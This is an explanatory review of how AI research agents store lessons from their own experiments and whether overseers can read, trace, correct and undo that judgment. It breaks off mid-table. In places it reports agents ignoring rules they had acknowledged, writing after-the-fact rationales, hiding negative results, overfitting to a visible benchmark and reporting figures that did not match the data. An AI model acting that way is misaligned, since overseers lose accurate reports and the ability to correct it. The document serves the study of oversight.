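# Legibility to human overseers of research judgment that AI agents learn from their own experiments

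## What does it mean for an agent's research judgment to be legible?

AI agents now do a good deal of the practical work of machine-learning research. Such an agent is a language model with tools for searching the literature, writing code and running experiments, and it can read the output and decide what to run next. An automated researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. An overseer is a person responsible for checking what the agent does and why.

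An agent that can run hundreds of experiments in a week needs a way to choose among them. Research judgment, which researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose which questions, methods and experiments are worth pursuing, and when to stop. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) defines taste as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) emphasizes that the researcher has to judge an experiment before knowing its outcome. Neither definition mentions stopping, but a researcher who is slow to abandon a dead end loses the benefit of earlier good choices.

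An agent can learn research judgment from its own results. That judgment is legible when it is stored in a form that lets a person read what the agent learned and on what evidence.

### Judgment from papers and judgment from experiments

A language model gets its first research judgment from people. Its training text includes papers, textbooks and technical discussion, which people have selected and corrected through review, publication and teaching. A model trained on thousands of papers about cleaning training data will tend to suggest cleaning the training data, without having run any experiments.

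Zhong and colleagues tested how well agents can develop research ideas from reading alone. They froze the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025, had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from it, and compared the proposals with papers the same communities published in 2026. As a human baseline, they scored the 2026 papers against one another. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on the literature they cited and about 18% on the ideas they stated. They often took up the same problems as the human researchers but seldom arrived at the same concrete approach. Matching the community's papers doesn't make a proposal right, and an unmatched proposal could be a missed opportunity, but the unmatched proposals fared worst in blinded expert review.

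The other source is the agent's own results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, August 2026) describes agents that propose a method for reducing a fault, such as deception, in a small language model. They train the model for about 30 minutes, receive a score and propose again, for up to 48 hours. People chose the benchmarks that produce the score, but no referee or teacher intervenes between a result and the next proposal.

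Designers can also mix the two. One prompt in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tells an agent to reflect on leaders of its field, such as Geoffrey Hinton, pick the heuristic that suits it best, and write that taste into its own standing instructions so that it persists after the next failed experiment. The resulting text is readable, but it records human judgment and is meant to keep the agent's own experience from changing that judgment.

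### Files, sessions and weights

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes one step of an agent's work with two equations:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step *t*, the model π chooses the action *a* based on its current input *x*, what the operation R reads from memory *M*, and its goals *g*. Its weights θ are the numerical parameters that training changes. The operation U then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any reward *r*. Past experience can therefore affect the next action through *M* or θ. The equations update *M* at every step but never update θ, because changing the weights takes a separate round of training.

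Written files are the simplest kind of M. An experiment log is the raw record of what the agent ran, including code, settings, outputs and the agent's messages. A lesson is a short conclusion that the agent writes from past experiments for its own later use, and a lesson library is the collection of lessons it consults on later tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents start every iteration in a fresh session, so they rely on a persistent file of what each one has tried and scored to continue from earlier work.

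The second place is the continuing session. While an agent keeps working in one context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once), its earlier outputs stay in view and shape what it does next. A person can read that transcript, but not the internal states the model computes from it. When the window fills up, the software around the model condenses the older part. Du points out that each round of condensing drops rare details, so an instruction never to touch the production database may survive the first summary and vanish by the third. An agent can also lose context by accident. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a software fault forced 14 resets of one agent's session in a six-day run, and each reset erased accumulated context.

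The third place an agent's research judgment can be stored is the model's weights. Developers can train the model on its rollouts (complete attempts at a task), for instance with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that earned reward more probable. One advantage is that the weights stay the same size, whereas an external store grows with every experience, as *Externalise the Memory* (2026) observes about robots and other embodied agents. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes text-like memory as something people can inspect, edit and trace decisions back to, and memory in the weights as implicit and hard to update, with a risk of losing older material. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that also handle images and sound, largely agrees and adds that deletion is hard. *Route to Remember* (2026) gives some experimental support from a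 related problem. It trained facts about users into a model's weights and found that the model did well on recent facts, lost older ones, and could not tell when a fact had never been recorded. An overseer would worry about the same weaknesses in research judgment, although the experiment only covered facts about users.

### What an overseer may want

"Legible" can sound like a single property. An overseer who asks about an agent's judgment may want any of five things:

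- to read what the agent learned;
- to see the evidence, which takes provenance, a recorded link from a lesson or decision back to the experiments behind it;
- to know that the agent used it. A faithful lesson is one whose content causally affects the agent's choices, so that changing the lesson changes them;
- to correct it, for example by narrowing a lesson that claims too much;
- to undo it, so that the experience no longer influences what the agent does.

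Legibility in the strict sense covers only whether an overseer can read an agent's lessons and see the evidence for them. A clear lesson may not be linked to any run, and a complete log may contain no lessons, which leaves the overseer to guess the conclusion from the evidence. Correcting a lesson does not undo its effects, because the agent acts on its memory and then writes down what happened. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute a memory store for many steps. By the time a person rewrites the entry, the agent may have chosen a project because of it and drawn more lessons from that project.

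### Forty trials, told twice

Suppose an automated researcher runs 40 short trials to improve a small language model. In 20 of them it changes how it filters the training data, and 12 of these changes help. In the other 20 it changes the model's architecture, and 4 help. If both kinds of change were equally likely to help, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 2% of such sets of trials (Fisher's exact test, two-sided), so a preference for filtering is reasonable on this project. On its next project, with a different model and different data, the agent tries data filtering first, and the overseer asks why.

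In the first version, the agent ended the earlier project by writing a lesson to a file: "Data filtering helped in 12 of 20 trials, architecture changes in 4 of 20. Try filtering first." It listed the identifiers of the 40 runs beside the lesson, and loaded the file when the new project began.

In the second version, the agent wrote nothing down. The developer included the 40 trials among the many thousands of rollouts it trained the model on, and the model now proposes filtering first more often. If the overseer asks why, the model will probably give a sensible answer about data quality, but that answer could come as much from published papers as from the 40 trials.

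| The overseer wants to | Written lesson | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | Opens the file | Can only observe a tendency across many proposals |
| See the evidence | Follows the identifiers to 40 log entries | May still hold the rollouts, but nothing ties this preference to those 40 |
| Know it was used | Alters the lesson, reruns the planning step, compares | Can compare the model before and after the update, which mixes in every other rollout |
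| Correct it | Adds "on noisy web data only" | Trains again and checks for side effects |
| Undo it | Deletes the lesson and tracks down what the agent built on it | Restores the old weights and loses everything else learned since |

The last cell has an exception. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to an unchanged model, which a developer can remove without disturbing the rest. A developer who had trained these 40 trials into a separate adapter could remove them. If the agent had instead continued in the same session, the overseer would have all 40 outputs in the transcript but no statement of which ones had mattered.

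Even the written version of the lesson leaves many questions open. For example, it does not record whether the 12 successes came from one unusually dirty dataset, which a reader would have to check in the log.

### A readable record is not yet a reason

For an overseer's purposes, a reason is something that affected the agent's choice. A written record can list accurate, sensible considerations that had no effect on that choice.

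The agent might have chosen data filtering without the lesson. Models trained on the same human text tend to come up with the same ideas first. Kanke gave current models recent papers and asked for follow-up experiments, and 44% of the proposals matched lists of obvious next steps that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four strongest models, working singly and in teams, all proposed the same check first. If a model leans towards data filtering before running any trials, the lesson may add nothing. Deleting the lesson and finding the choice unchanged would not fully settle whether the lesson influenced it. Either the lesson or the prior leaning might have been enough on its own, so replacing the lesson with its opposite is a better test.

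An agent can also write its account of a method after seeing the result. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues have each agent write a short paper on its method and the motivation for it, and the system freezes the text before any result arrives. A second model then compares the paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially. An agent could still choose a method because something similar topped the leaderboard and then write a respectable motivation for it, and a comparison with the code would not catch that.

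Agents sometimes read notes and do not follow them. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules on how long to explore before settling on an approach; the agents acknowledged the rules early on and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which models kept a scratchpad of lessons through 30 trials of a complex board game and played no better at the end. The scores alone do not show whether the lessons were poor or the models failed to apply them.

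### Where nobody can check the result

Legibility matters fairly little for some research if the agent's choices work. If filtering raises accuracy on test data that the agent has never seen, the overseer can use the improvement without knowing why the agent chose to filter. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because public benchmarks already measure them. On those problems, 30 runs that began from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

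*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". One of the paper's examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing.

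Their argument concerns alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and it does not depend on the agent being malicious. Agents trained on flawed human judgments will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss, and training for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Alignment research lacks a safe way to do this, because the test that reveals the error may be the release of a dangerous system. Ten papers by agents with the same weights may also look like independent confirmations when they all rest on one assumption. A preference trained into those weights would be such an assumption, shared by every copy of the agent.

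When the outcome doesn't show whether a research choice was good, overseers can examine little besides the reasons for it. People who judge research directions badly may still judge the reasons better, because a reason breaks into smaller claims, some of which are easy to check. For example, the record shows whether 12 of 20 filtering trials helped. Whether trials on a small model are informative about the next project is still a judgment call, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some such calls to remain however a hard task is split into easier ones. They also warn that agents may come to rely on arguments people cannot follow. And if developers reward agents for persuasive rationales, the same pressure that hides errors in results will also hide errors in the rationales. Bowkis and colleagues make a conceptual argument, with examples from current models but no experiment of their own. Still,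 their point about setting research directions seems hard to avoid, since a direction rarely comes with a score.

### How good the judgment is now

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions in what they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results. Each agent had six days, GPU time and $3,000 of model usage. Both of the agents' papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept.

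The agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and started from hypotheses that Kirgis and colleagues found close to their own early ideas. They went wrong in reading the results and deciding what to do about them, and Kirgis and colleagues put poor judgment about the standard for publishable research first among five recurring failures. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The agent had in effect drawn a lesson from its own experiments, and that lesson steered the rest of the project. The lesson was readable and came with its evidence, but the agent was wrong to draw it. Because the agent had written the inference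 down, Nguyen could point to the step that failed.

The sample is only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and the core team says it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software reproduced most of the failures. The coauthors disagree on whether to call the problem poor judgment, lack of creativity or a habit of committing too early.

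Newer models are better at proposing experiments than at choosing among them. Kanke had six of these models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, propose and rank small experiments, and then had nearly all of the 415 run, whatever their rank. Model auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had listed first. Kanke also cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of the four leading laboratories it examined relied on its internal agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

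## How do agents write down what they learn from experiments?

An agent that keeps its lessons in writing repeats four steps. It writes something down after an experiment, stores it, retrieves it later, and uses it to choose what to do next. The agent in the 40-trial example took all four steps when it saved its lesson about data filtering and followed it on the next project. At each step, the agent's designers make choices that affect how much an overseer can later learn from the file.

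### Write, store, retrieve, use

A language model writes the notes, often the same one that ran the experiment. It can copy a result unchanged (trial 14, stricter filter, accuracy up 0.4 points) or state a conclusion (filtering helps). *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes episodic memory, which records what happened and when, from semantic memory, which holds stable facts, and procedural memory, which holds reusable routines. An experiment log is episodic. A lesson is usually both semantic and procedural, because it combines a fact ("filtering helped more often") with a routine ("try filtering first").

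Agents also need a way to decide which results to record. According to the same survey, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning instead of hand-written rules to teach agents what to keep in their working context. An agent trained this way may write readable notes while its judgment about what to note is stored in its weights, where overseers can't read it directly.

Agents can record what they learn in a text file, a structured set of records, or an index that finds entries by similarity of meaning. The format matters less to an overseer than whether old entries are kept. If the agent only adds entries, the store grows and every earlier version survives. If the agent rewrites the store, it stays short, but the old text is lost unless the software keeps a copy.

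An agent with a small library of lessons can read all of it before each decision. With a larger library, the software has to select which lessons the agent reads, so the agent may miss a correct one. An overseer who wants to know why the agent made a particular decision therefore needs a record of which lessons the agent loaded for it, as well as the library.

The retrieved text then enters the context window with the task and the agent's instructions, and the model's training also influences its choice. The file doesn't show how much the lesson affected that choice, and finding out takes an experiment on the agent. The result of the choice goes back into the store, which can make a mistaken lesson harder to correct. For example, an agent that believes in filtering will run mostly filtering trials, so its log will contain few architecture trials that could prove it wrong.

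### From reflections to lesson libraries

In Reflexion (2023), an early version of the cycle, an agent that fails at a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying the same task again. The notes are narrow because each concerns a single task and the agent writes one only after a failure.

ExpeL (2024) made the notes more general. Its agent works through a set of practice tasks, compares its successes with its failures, and writes down insights that it reads when working on new tasks.

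Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) dropped the separate practice phase. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an external memory of reusable strategies and code snippets, which the model updates as it works through new problems. It needs no correct answers, because the model selects what to keep from its own attempts. That makes it easy to use on new kinds of problem, but the model can also mistake a wrong answer for a correct one and store it as a strategy. ReasoningBank (2025) stores structured items of reasoning from both failed and successful attempts, and retrieves those that fit the new task.

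Over these two years, the notes came to cover more tasks and last longer, but they also became harder to trace to the attempts behind them. The reader of a Reflexion note can look at the one failed attempt that prompted it, but a strategy in a cheatsheet may draw on dozens of problems, and the reader may have no way to tell which ones.

### Research agents in 2026

A research agent has a harder job than these systems because one experiment can take hours, and the result may hold only for the model and data used.

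*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that works over many sessions on open mathematical problems, such as fitting 34 regular pentagons into the smallest possible triangle. The model's weights stay fixed, so what the agent learns in one session reaches the next only through stored records. The memory holds the research context, lessons, and dead ends, which are abandoned approaches with the agent's reasons for abandoning them. At the end of a session, the agent writes a handover note with the current state and next steps. In the next session, the agent receives the relevant records and can open the code and results they refer to. Abandoned work also stays in a versioned repository, so a person can reopen it and judge whether the agent gave up too early.

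Épi produced 120 record-setting results in a few days, and a fixed program checked each one. That program can confirm, for example, that pentagons do not overlap, but it can't confirm a lesson about why a method failed. To check such lessons, Épi has a different model review the attempts so far and judge whether the agent has interpreted its progress correctly. The agent saves the review and the reviewer's identity for later sessions. This gives readers a second opinion on the lesson, though it comes from another language model.

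*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent redesign its own memory in the middle of a project. A persistent history holds every candidate program with its score, its feedback and the program it descended from, along with the changes the agent has made to itself. The agent can revise everything else, including the search method, the tools and the working memory. It changed its memory in all 21 test runs. On some tasks, the memory began as a summary of past results and became a way to assign topics to the agent's helpers.

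One of those changes was to what the agent saved as a record. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The agent had been saving the programs that built its arrangements, but their output depended on running time, and rerunning one did not reproduce the best arrangement. After noticing this, the agent began storing the arrangement itself, as numbers it could verify. That ended a plateau of 17 attempts and raised the sum from 2.6287 to 2.6353, although two of the competing systems still did slightly better. Entries from different stages of a project may therefore not record the same things, but an overseer can see where the switch happened in the list of revisions. Ahmed and colleagues leave controlled tests of individual revisions to future work, so the contribution of any one change is uncertain.

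Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, divide the writing among several agents. Their system, ADE, looks for better ways to select training data, design rewards and order training examples. It calls a research direction a Plan and a single experiment within it a Trial. Before any Trial, the Plan has to state a hypothesis, the expected observations, and the conditions for rejecting the hypothesis.

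After the Trial, an Analyzer agent studies the results without seeing the Plan or the hypothesis, which makes it harder to slant the description towards the expected answer. A Summarizer then compares the analysis with the hypothesis and updates the Plan Memory, which keeps that direction's findings, contradictions and open questions. Another Summarizer merges the update into a Run Memory for the agent that picks the next direction. Each finding is stored with its source Trials, scope and status. The software around the agents determines whether the Trial carried out the strategy as planned and whether it beat the comparison target. ADE stores these conclusions apart from the model's interpretation, so a reader can tell measured facts from a model's opinion.

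In one run on selecting code examples, the agents tried shorter reasoning traces without success. A later Plan used that finding, keeping lengths matched and reducing repetition instead. This raised the share of test problems solved in at least one of three attempts to 48.06%, from 44.87% for the earlier strategy the Plan built on.

### Separating evidence from claims

Of these systems, CaliMem looks most closely at how lessons go wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALIMEM*, studied agents that choose which part of a dataset to train a fixed model on, mostly in biology. The agent proposes a selection, trains the model, sees a score and tries again, usually 15 times. Its memory after trial *t* has two parts:

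Mₜ = (Eₜ, Cₜ)

The evidence *E* contains the selections tried so far with their scores, plus facts such as how many examples each class has. The claims *C* contain what the agent believes the evidence means. The agent reads the whole memory before every choice and rewrites the claims after every result.

Writing the claims down revealed that the agent tended to overgeneralize. In one task, it was keeping only the examples whose labels a classifier predicted confidently. When it also rebalanced the data by evening out the number of examples per class, the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent concluded that rebalancing does not help and stopped considering it, but the trial had shown only that rebalancing lowered the score when combined with that filter.

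The remedy is to make the agent commit itself first. Before each trial it records a predicted score ŷₜ, the evidence and claims behind the prediction, and an outcome that would challenge those claims. Afterwards it computes two numbers:

rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

Δₜ = yₜ − y*ₜ₋₁

Here *y* is the observed score and *y\** the best score before the trial. Δ tells the agent whether to keep the new selection, and *r* tells it how wrong its expectations were. A trial can set a new best score and still miss the prediction badly, and an agent that looks only at whether the score went up would never notice. In the rebalancing example, an agent that had expected a gain of 0.01 and saw a loss of 0.007 would blame the combination with the filter and keep rebalancing open. (Li and colleagues adapted that half of the example from another run, so it is partly an illustration.)

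The measured effect is modest but fairly consistent. On two biological tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, memory alone raised the score by 0.44 and 1.71 points over a basic agent, and adding prediction to memory raised it by a further 0.54 and 1.65. Prediction without memory changed the scores by −0.09 and +0.54, so an agent seems to need somewhere to write down the surprises it notices.

Li and colleagues also froze the memory partway through a run, gave it to a fresh agent with a few basic facts, and asked the agent to forecast the scores of later trials. The forecasts for a given trial generally improved as the memory covered more of the run, though the pattern was weaker on one kind of task. In some of these tests, one model read notes that a different model had written, so the notes can inform models other than the one that wrote them.

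### One lesson, written out in full

An insight card is a lesson with six fixed fields: claim, evidence, confidence, scope, recommended action and failure conditions. Together, ADE and CaliMem record something close to most of these fields, though neither uses this exact list.

The lesson from the 40 trials covers only part of the card. It gives the counts (12 of 20 against 4 of 20), the run identifiers and an action. Suppose the log shows that half the trials of each kind used uncleaned web text and half used encyclopedia articles, which editors had already cleaned. The full card might look like this:

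| Field | Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On uncleaned web text, filtering the training data helped more often than changing the architecture. | Whether the evidence supports this and nothing wider |
| Evidence | Web text: filtering helped in 9 of 10 trials (runs 1–10), architecture changes in 2 of 10 (runs 21–30). Encyclopedia text: 3 of 10 (runs 11–20) and 2 of 10 (runs 31–40). | The count, and what "helped" meant in each run |
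| Confidence | 80% that filtering will help more often again on such text. One training run per trial. I noticed the difference between datasets after seeing the results. | Whether claims at 80% come true about 80% of the time, over many cards |
| Scope | One small language model; web text that nobody had cleaned. | Whether the next project falls inside these limits |
| Recommended action | On a similar project, spend the first five trials on filtering, then try architecture changes. | Whether the agent did this, from the next log |
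| Failure conditions | Drop the lesson if fewer than two of those five trials help. Do not apply it to data that someone has already filtered. | Whether the agent dropped it when it should have |

The one-line version was accurate, but it would have misled the agent on any project with clean text. On the encyclopedia articles, the difference between 3 successes in 10 and 2 in 10 is too small to act on.

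The evidence field helps the reader most, because a person can check it against the claim with little knowledge of machine learning. On web text alone, a gap as wide as 9 against 2 would turn up in about 0.5% of such sets of trials if both kinds of change were equally likely to help. This figure makes the lesson look better supported than it is, because the agent divided the trials by dataset only after seeing the scores, and anyone who divides results in enough ways will find a striking gap. The remark in the confidence field lets the reader allow for this.

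Separating the recommended action from the claim lets an overseer accept one and reject the other. The counts leave out the size of each gain. If the four successful architecture changes each gave a big improvement and the filtering gains were tiny, the claim would still be true but the recommendation would be poor. The card lists the runs, where an overseer can check the sizes.

Confidence is the least useful field on a single card, because one outcome can't show that an 80% forecast was wrong. It becomes useful when an overseer can score a few dozen cards together.

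Flaws in a score also affect the evidence drawn from it. Ding and colleagues let their agents learn from one mathematics benchmark and kept others hidden. In the later part of one set of runs, the average score on the visible benchmark rose from 47.78% to 54.44%, while on a hidden one it fell from a peak of 46.67% to 41.11%. Findings from that period may describe the visible benchmark more than they describe good training data, so a careful scope field would name the benchmark.

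### What gets lost between the log and the lesson

Condensing 40 logs into six fields discards a lot of detail, and most of that loss is intended. It becomes harmful when the remaining lesson is so general that it applies to any experiment. Zhang and colleagues use "brevity bias" for the tendency of systems that optimize their own instructions to drift towards short, generic ones. They cite a case in which repeated optimization kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The research equivalent would be "clean the data carefully", which no trial could contradict and which gives an overseer nothing to check.

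An agent that rewrites all its notes can lose most of their content in one step. Zhang and colleagues ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications through code. The model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens (word fragments) long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This case study of one method on one benchmark doesn't show how often collapse happens, but any system that lets a model rewrite its entire memory runs the same risk.

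Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores lessons as separate bullets. They used the same model for three roles: solving the task, drawing lessons from the attempt, and turning those lessons into small additions. Ordinary code then merges the additions into the list. Because the model never rewrites the whole list, a single bad step can't erase it. Each bullet has an identifier and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. A reader can see, for example, that the agent marked a bullet helpful nine times, but can't use the counters to find the experiment it came from.

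Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones. The notes at step 60 were perhaps 14,000 words long. Overseers may not have time to read notes that suit the agent.

Information is also lost, less noticeably, when the agent changes a single claim. CaliMem's agent rewrites its claims after each result, so the final file may no longer contain the belief that led to a choice at trial 12. An overseer asking about that choice needs the file as it stood then. ADE handles this by giving every planning decision a fixed snapshot of the shared findings. Saving each version takes few resources, and without it an overseer may read reasons that the agent acquired after the decision.

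Negative results can go missing in several ways. ADE keeps drafts and small test runs out of memory because they do not train the target model. This is sensible, but someone who reads only the memory can't tell how many versions came before the one that ran. Organon's initial rule kept only the highest-scoring programs in the active pool. On one task, the agent later worked out that its big improvements had all come from compact programs, which the rule had been removing from the pool. It could see this because the full history still listed them.

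A failed trial may also not have tested the idea at all. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, a basic agent tried to select the unperturbed cells with the highest counts for its training set, but a bug left the selection unchanged and the score stayed at 67.53. The agent spotted the bug and noted that it had learned nothing from the trial. On the next trial it picked the cells with the most detected genes, and the score rose to 77.23, the largest gain of the run. Had it written "choosing these cells by quality makes no difference", it might have abandoned the direction that helped most, and the lesson would have looked well supported to anyone who did not read the code.

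### An overclaim that anyone can read

CaliMem's published files include a claim that is stronger than its evidence. The task was to identify blood cell types from gene activity. By default the model used the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells. In trial 5 the agent dropped the sparsest of these, leaving 1,684, and the score fell from 89.84 to 88.96. In trial 10 it used all 2,191 available genes and the score fell to 85.85. The agent concluded from these two results that the 2,000-gene panel "is a sweet spot" and stopped looking.

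A reader can see the gap without knowing any biology. The agent had tried only one smaller panel and one larger one. Each trial changed which genes the model was given as well as how many, so the results may be weak evidence about the number 2,000. The drop in trial 5 was also small, and another trial in the same run moved the score by 0.34 points just by averaging the selection method over five random seeds. The agent tested both panels with a single selection of cells and did not revisit the genes after it later changed the cells.

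Li and colleagues present the claim as an example of memory working well, which is a reasonable reading because it connects two results that were five trials apart. Nothing in the run shows that 2,000 is wrong, but the claim leaves out the conditions under which it was tested. "Neither 1,684 nor 2,191 beat 2,000 with the cells chosen in trial 3" would have been accurate and would have left the question open. The agent wrote the broader version even though it was already making predictions before each trial, so the prediction step reduces overclaiming but doesn't prevent it.

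In the same memory file, as it stood before trial 12, the agent had written that its map of the problem was complete. It had recorded that only choosing the cleanest cells mattered and listed everything else as closed, including the method for scoring how clean a cell is. In trials 13 to 15 the agent nevertheless changed how it fitted that scoring method and reached 90.45, 90.81 and 91.27, its three best results.

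The published file is easier to read than the agent's raw memory. Because the raw memory builds up piece by piece and can be fragmented, Li and colleagues tidied it and sorted the entries into evidence and claims by hand. An overseer with the raw file would have to do that sorting before noticing that the sweet spot rested on two trials. One more trial, for example at 1,850 genes, would then test it.

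## Can an overseer trace a chosen direction back to a recorded experiment?

An overseer who wants to know why an agent chose a direction needs provenance for the choice as well as for the lessons in the agent's files. Ordinary provenance software records part of this, for example that one script produced a dataset and another trained a model on it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of these tools, argues that once a model makes choices inside the workflow, the record should also cover the model's input and state, the rule that turned its output into an action, and what happened as a result.

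### A signal, a path and a later change

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, tried to build such a record for research agents. They define research judgment by its effects, as "experience-backed behavior that changes what the researcher does next". On this definition, an agent that writes down a lesson has not yet learned anything. It has learned from a trial only if it later acts differently. An auditor therefore looks for three things:

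- a trial signal: something that a trial at iteration *t* revealed about a hypothesis, a metric or the research process;
- a trace path: the chain of files that carries the signal forward, such as a log, a review and a plan;
- a later change of behaviour at iteration *t + k*, such as a reordered plan, an extra check, a weaker claim or an abandoned branch.

The number *k* is the delay. The auditor counts an event only when files link all three parts. A parallel unit covers the harness, the software around the agents. In this unit, a recurring process failure has to lead to a new check, prompt or scheduling rule.

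SIBYL divides the work among agents with separate roles, including a planner, an experimenter, a critic, a supervisor and a writer. It saves their plans, logs, reviews and drafts to disk. The agents reflect on what went wrong, and the software sorts their reflections into categories and adds selected lessons to the prompts of the roles that need them. The writer works from a registry that links each claim to its evidence and labels how mature that evidence is. The writer can't present a pilot result as a finding.

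The design grew out of failures. In early versions the agents saved useful signals to files and then planned the next iteration without using them. Wang and colleagues describe six ways in which research agents lose experience:

- They finish a paper, and the polished text hides weak evidence.
- They write up a quick pilot as a general claim.
- They keep optimizing a metric after a trial has shown that the metric is broken.
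- They store a lesson as text, and it never reaches the role that needed it.
- They run more trials without getting better at ordering them or stopping them.
- They repeat the same process faults, such as missing files or stale tables, because nothing in the harness changes.

The fourth misleads overseers most, because someone who reads only the lesson file will think the agent has learned from the trial.

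### What the audit recovered

Wang and colleagues manually reviewed SIBYL's saved workspaces and marked eight events with high confidence. SIBYL's median delay in responding was one iteration and the longest was three, and in two of the eight events it responded within the same iteration. In one of those two, a pilot on image augmentation (training on altered copies of images) looked promising, but SIBYL blocked any general claim because the full-scale experiments had not run. In another event, the agents spent 54 minutes finding out that a caching method had a 15.2-fold overhead, and recorded that a ten-minute speed check would have caught it.

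SIBYL's central memory also holds 416 recurring issue patterns: 212 concern experiments, 89 writing, 84 analysis and 20 the system itself, but only four concern ideation and three planning. The categories are rough, and the software sends experiment issues to the planner too, but most of what SIBYL records seems to be about running and reporting experiments properly, with far less about which questions deserve an experiment.

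The clearest trace comes from a project on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. The agents were developing a controller that adjusts the penalty's strength during training. In the early iterations, the project's quality score fluctuated between 5 and 7 out of 10. In iterations 8 to 12, the agents repeatedly noted the same gaps in their reflections, including a set of equivalence tests that passed in only 6 of 12 comparisons. At iteration 13 they listed an unstable controller, mismatches with the raw logs, corrupted control runs, and hidden negative results for a comparison method. SIBYL sent the project back for repair.

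At iteration 14 the agents set a minimum for the controller's output, smoothed the output with a moving average and added a check on the training budget. The repaired controller passed all nine stability tests. The new plan had 14 tasks. The agents also narrowed one hypothesis and marked another as unsupported.

An overseer could use these files to find out why the agents suddenly spent an iteration on controller tests. The trace is less useful for explaining why the agents were working on weight decay at all. They formed that idea somewhere in iterations 0 to 7, and the published trace links no trial to it. The audit unit records changes of direction, so it provides little information about the choice that started the project.

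The median delay of one iteration is probably too low. In the weight-decay project, missing evidence on ImageNet, a large standard image dataset, was flagged in SIBYL's records for at least seven iterations. In another project, on sparse autoencoders (tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features), the agents had recommended a script to check the draft's numbers against the raw data nine times by iteration 8, and the draft contained a figure of 12.3% where the raw data gave 0.0%. The script was added at iteration 11. Wang and colleagues give the delay for this case as three iterations, which fits a count from the ninth recommendation but not from the first.

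The researchers who audited SIBYL acknowledge the audit's limits. It is retrospective, and they marked the events themselves in a system they had built while developing the theory. They didn't compare SIBYL with other systems or plant failures to see whether it would catch them. They also don't report how many useful signals led to nothing, so the eight events give no success rate. And a change that follows a signal may have had another cause.

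Another audit does include a comparison, but on a narrower question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system accepted and the sources, code or experiments cited for it. Their own system, XCientist, had drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7% across three research areas, lower than each of three other systems in all nine comparisons. A low rate means that the reported results match the work, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose that work over something else.

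*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes auditing each artifact, meaning any file or candidate the agent produces, together with its ancestry. Its list of minimum records includes the moments when a person steered the agent, which SIBYL's three-part unit leaves out. If the record shows that a developer told the agent to try filtering, the overseer doesn't need to work out how the 40 trials might have led to that choice.

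### A traceable choice and an untraceable one

Suppose the agent from the 40-trial example starts a new project on uncleaned web text, with its insight card in the library. Its plan begins with five filtering trials and cites the card. The plan also drops the project brief's idea of changing the order of the training examples. The agent's only comment on this is that order rarely matters for models of this size.

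| | Filtering first | Dropping example order |
|---|---|---|
| Trial signal | On web text, filtering helped in 9 of 10 trials and architecture changes in 2 of 10 | None: all 40 trials changed either the filter or the architecture |
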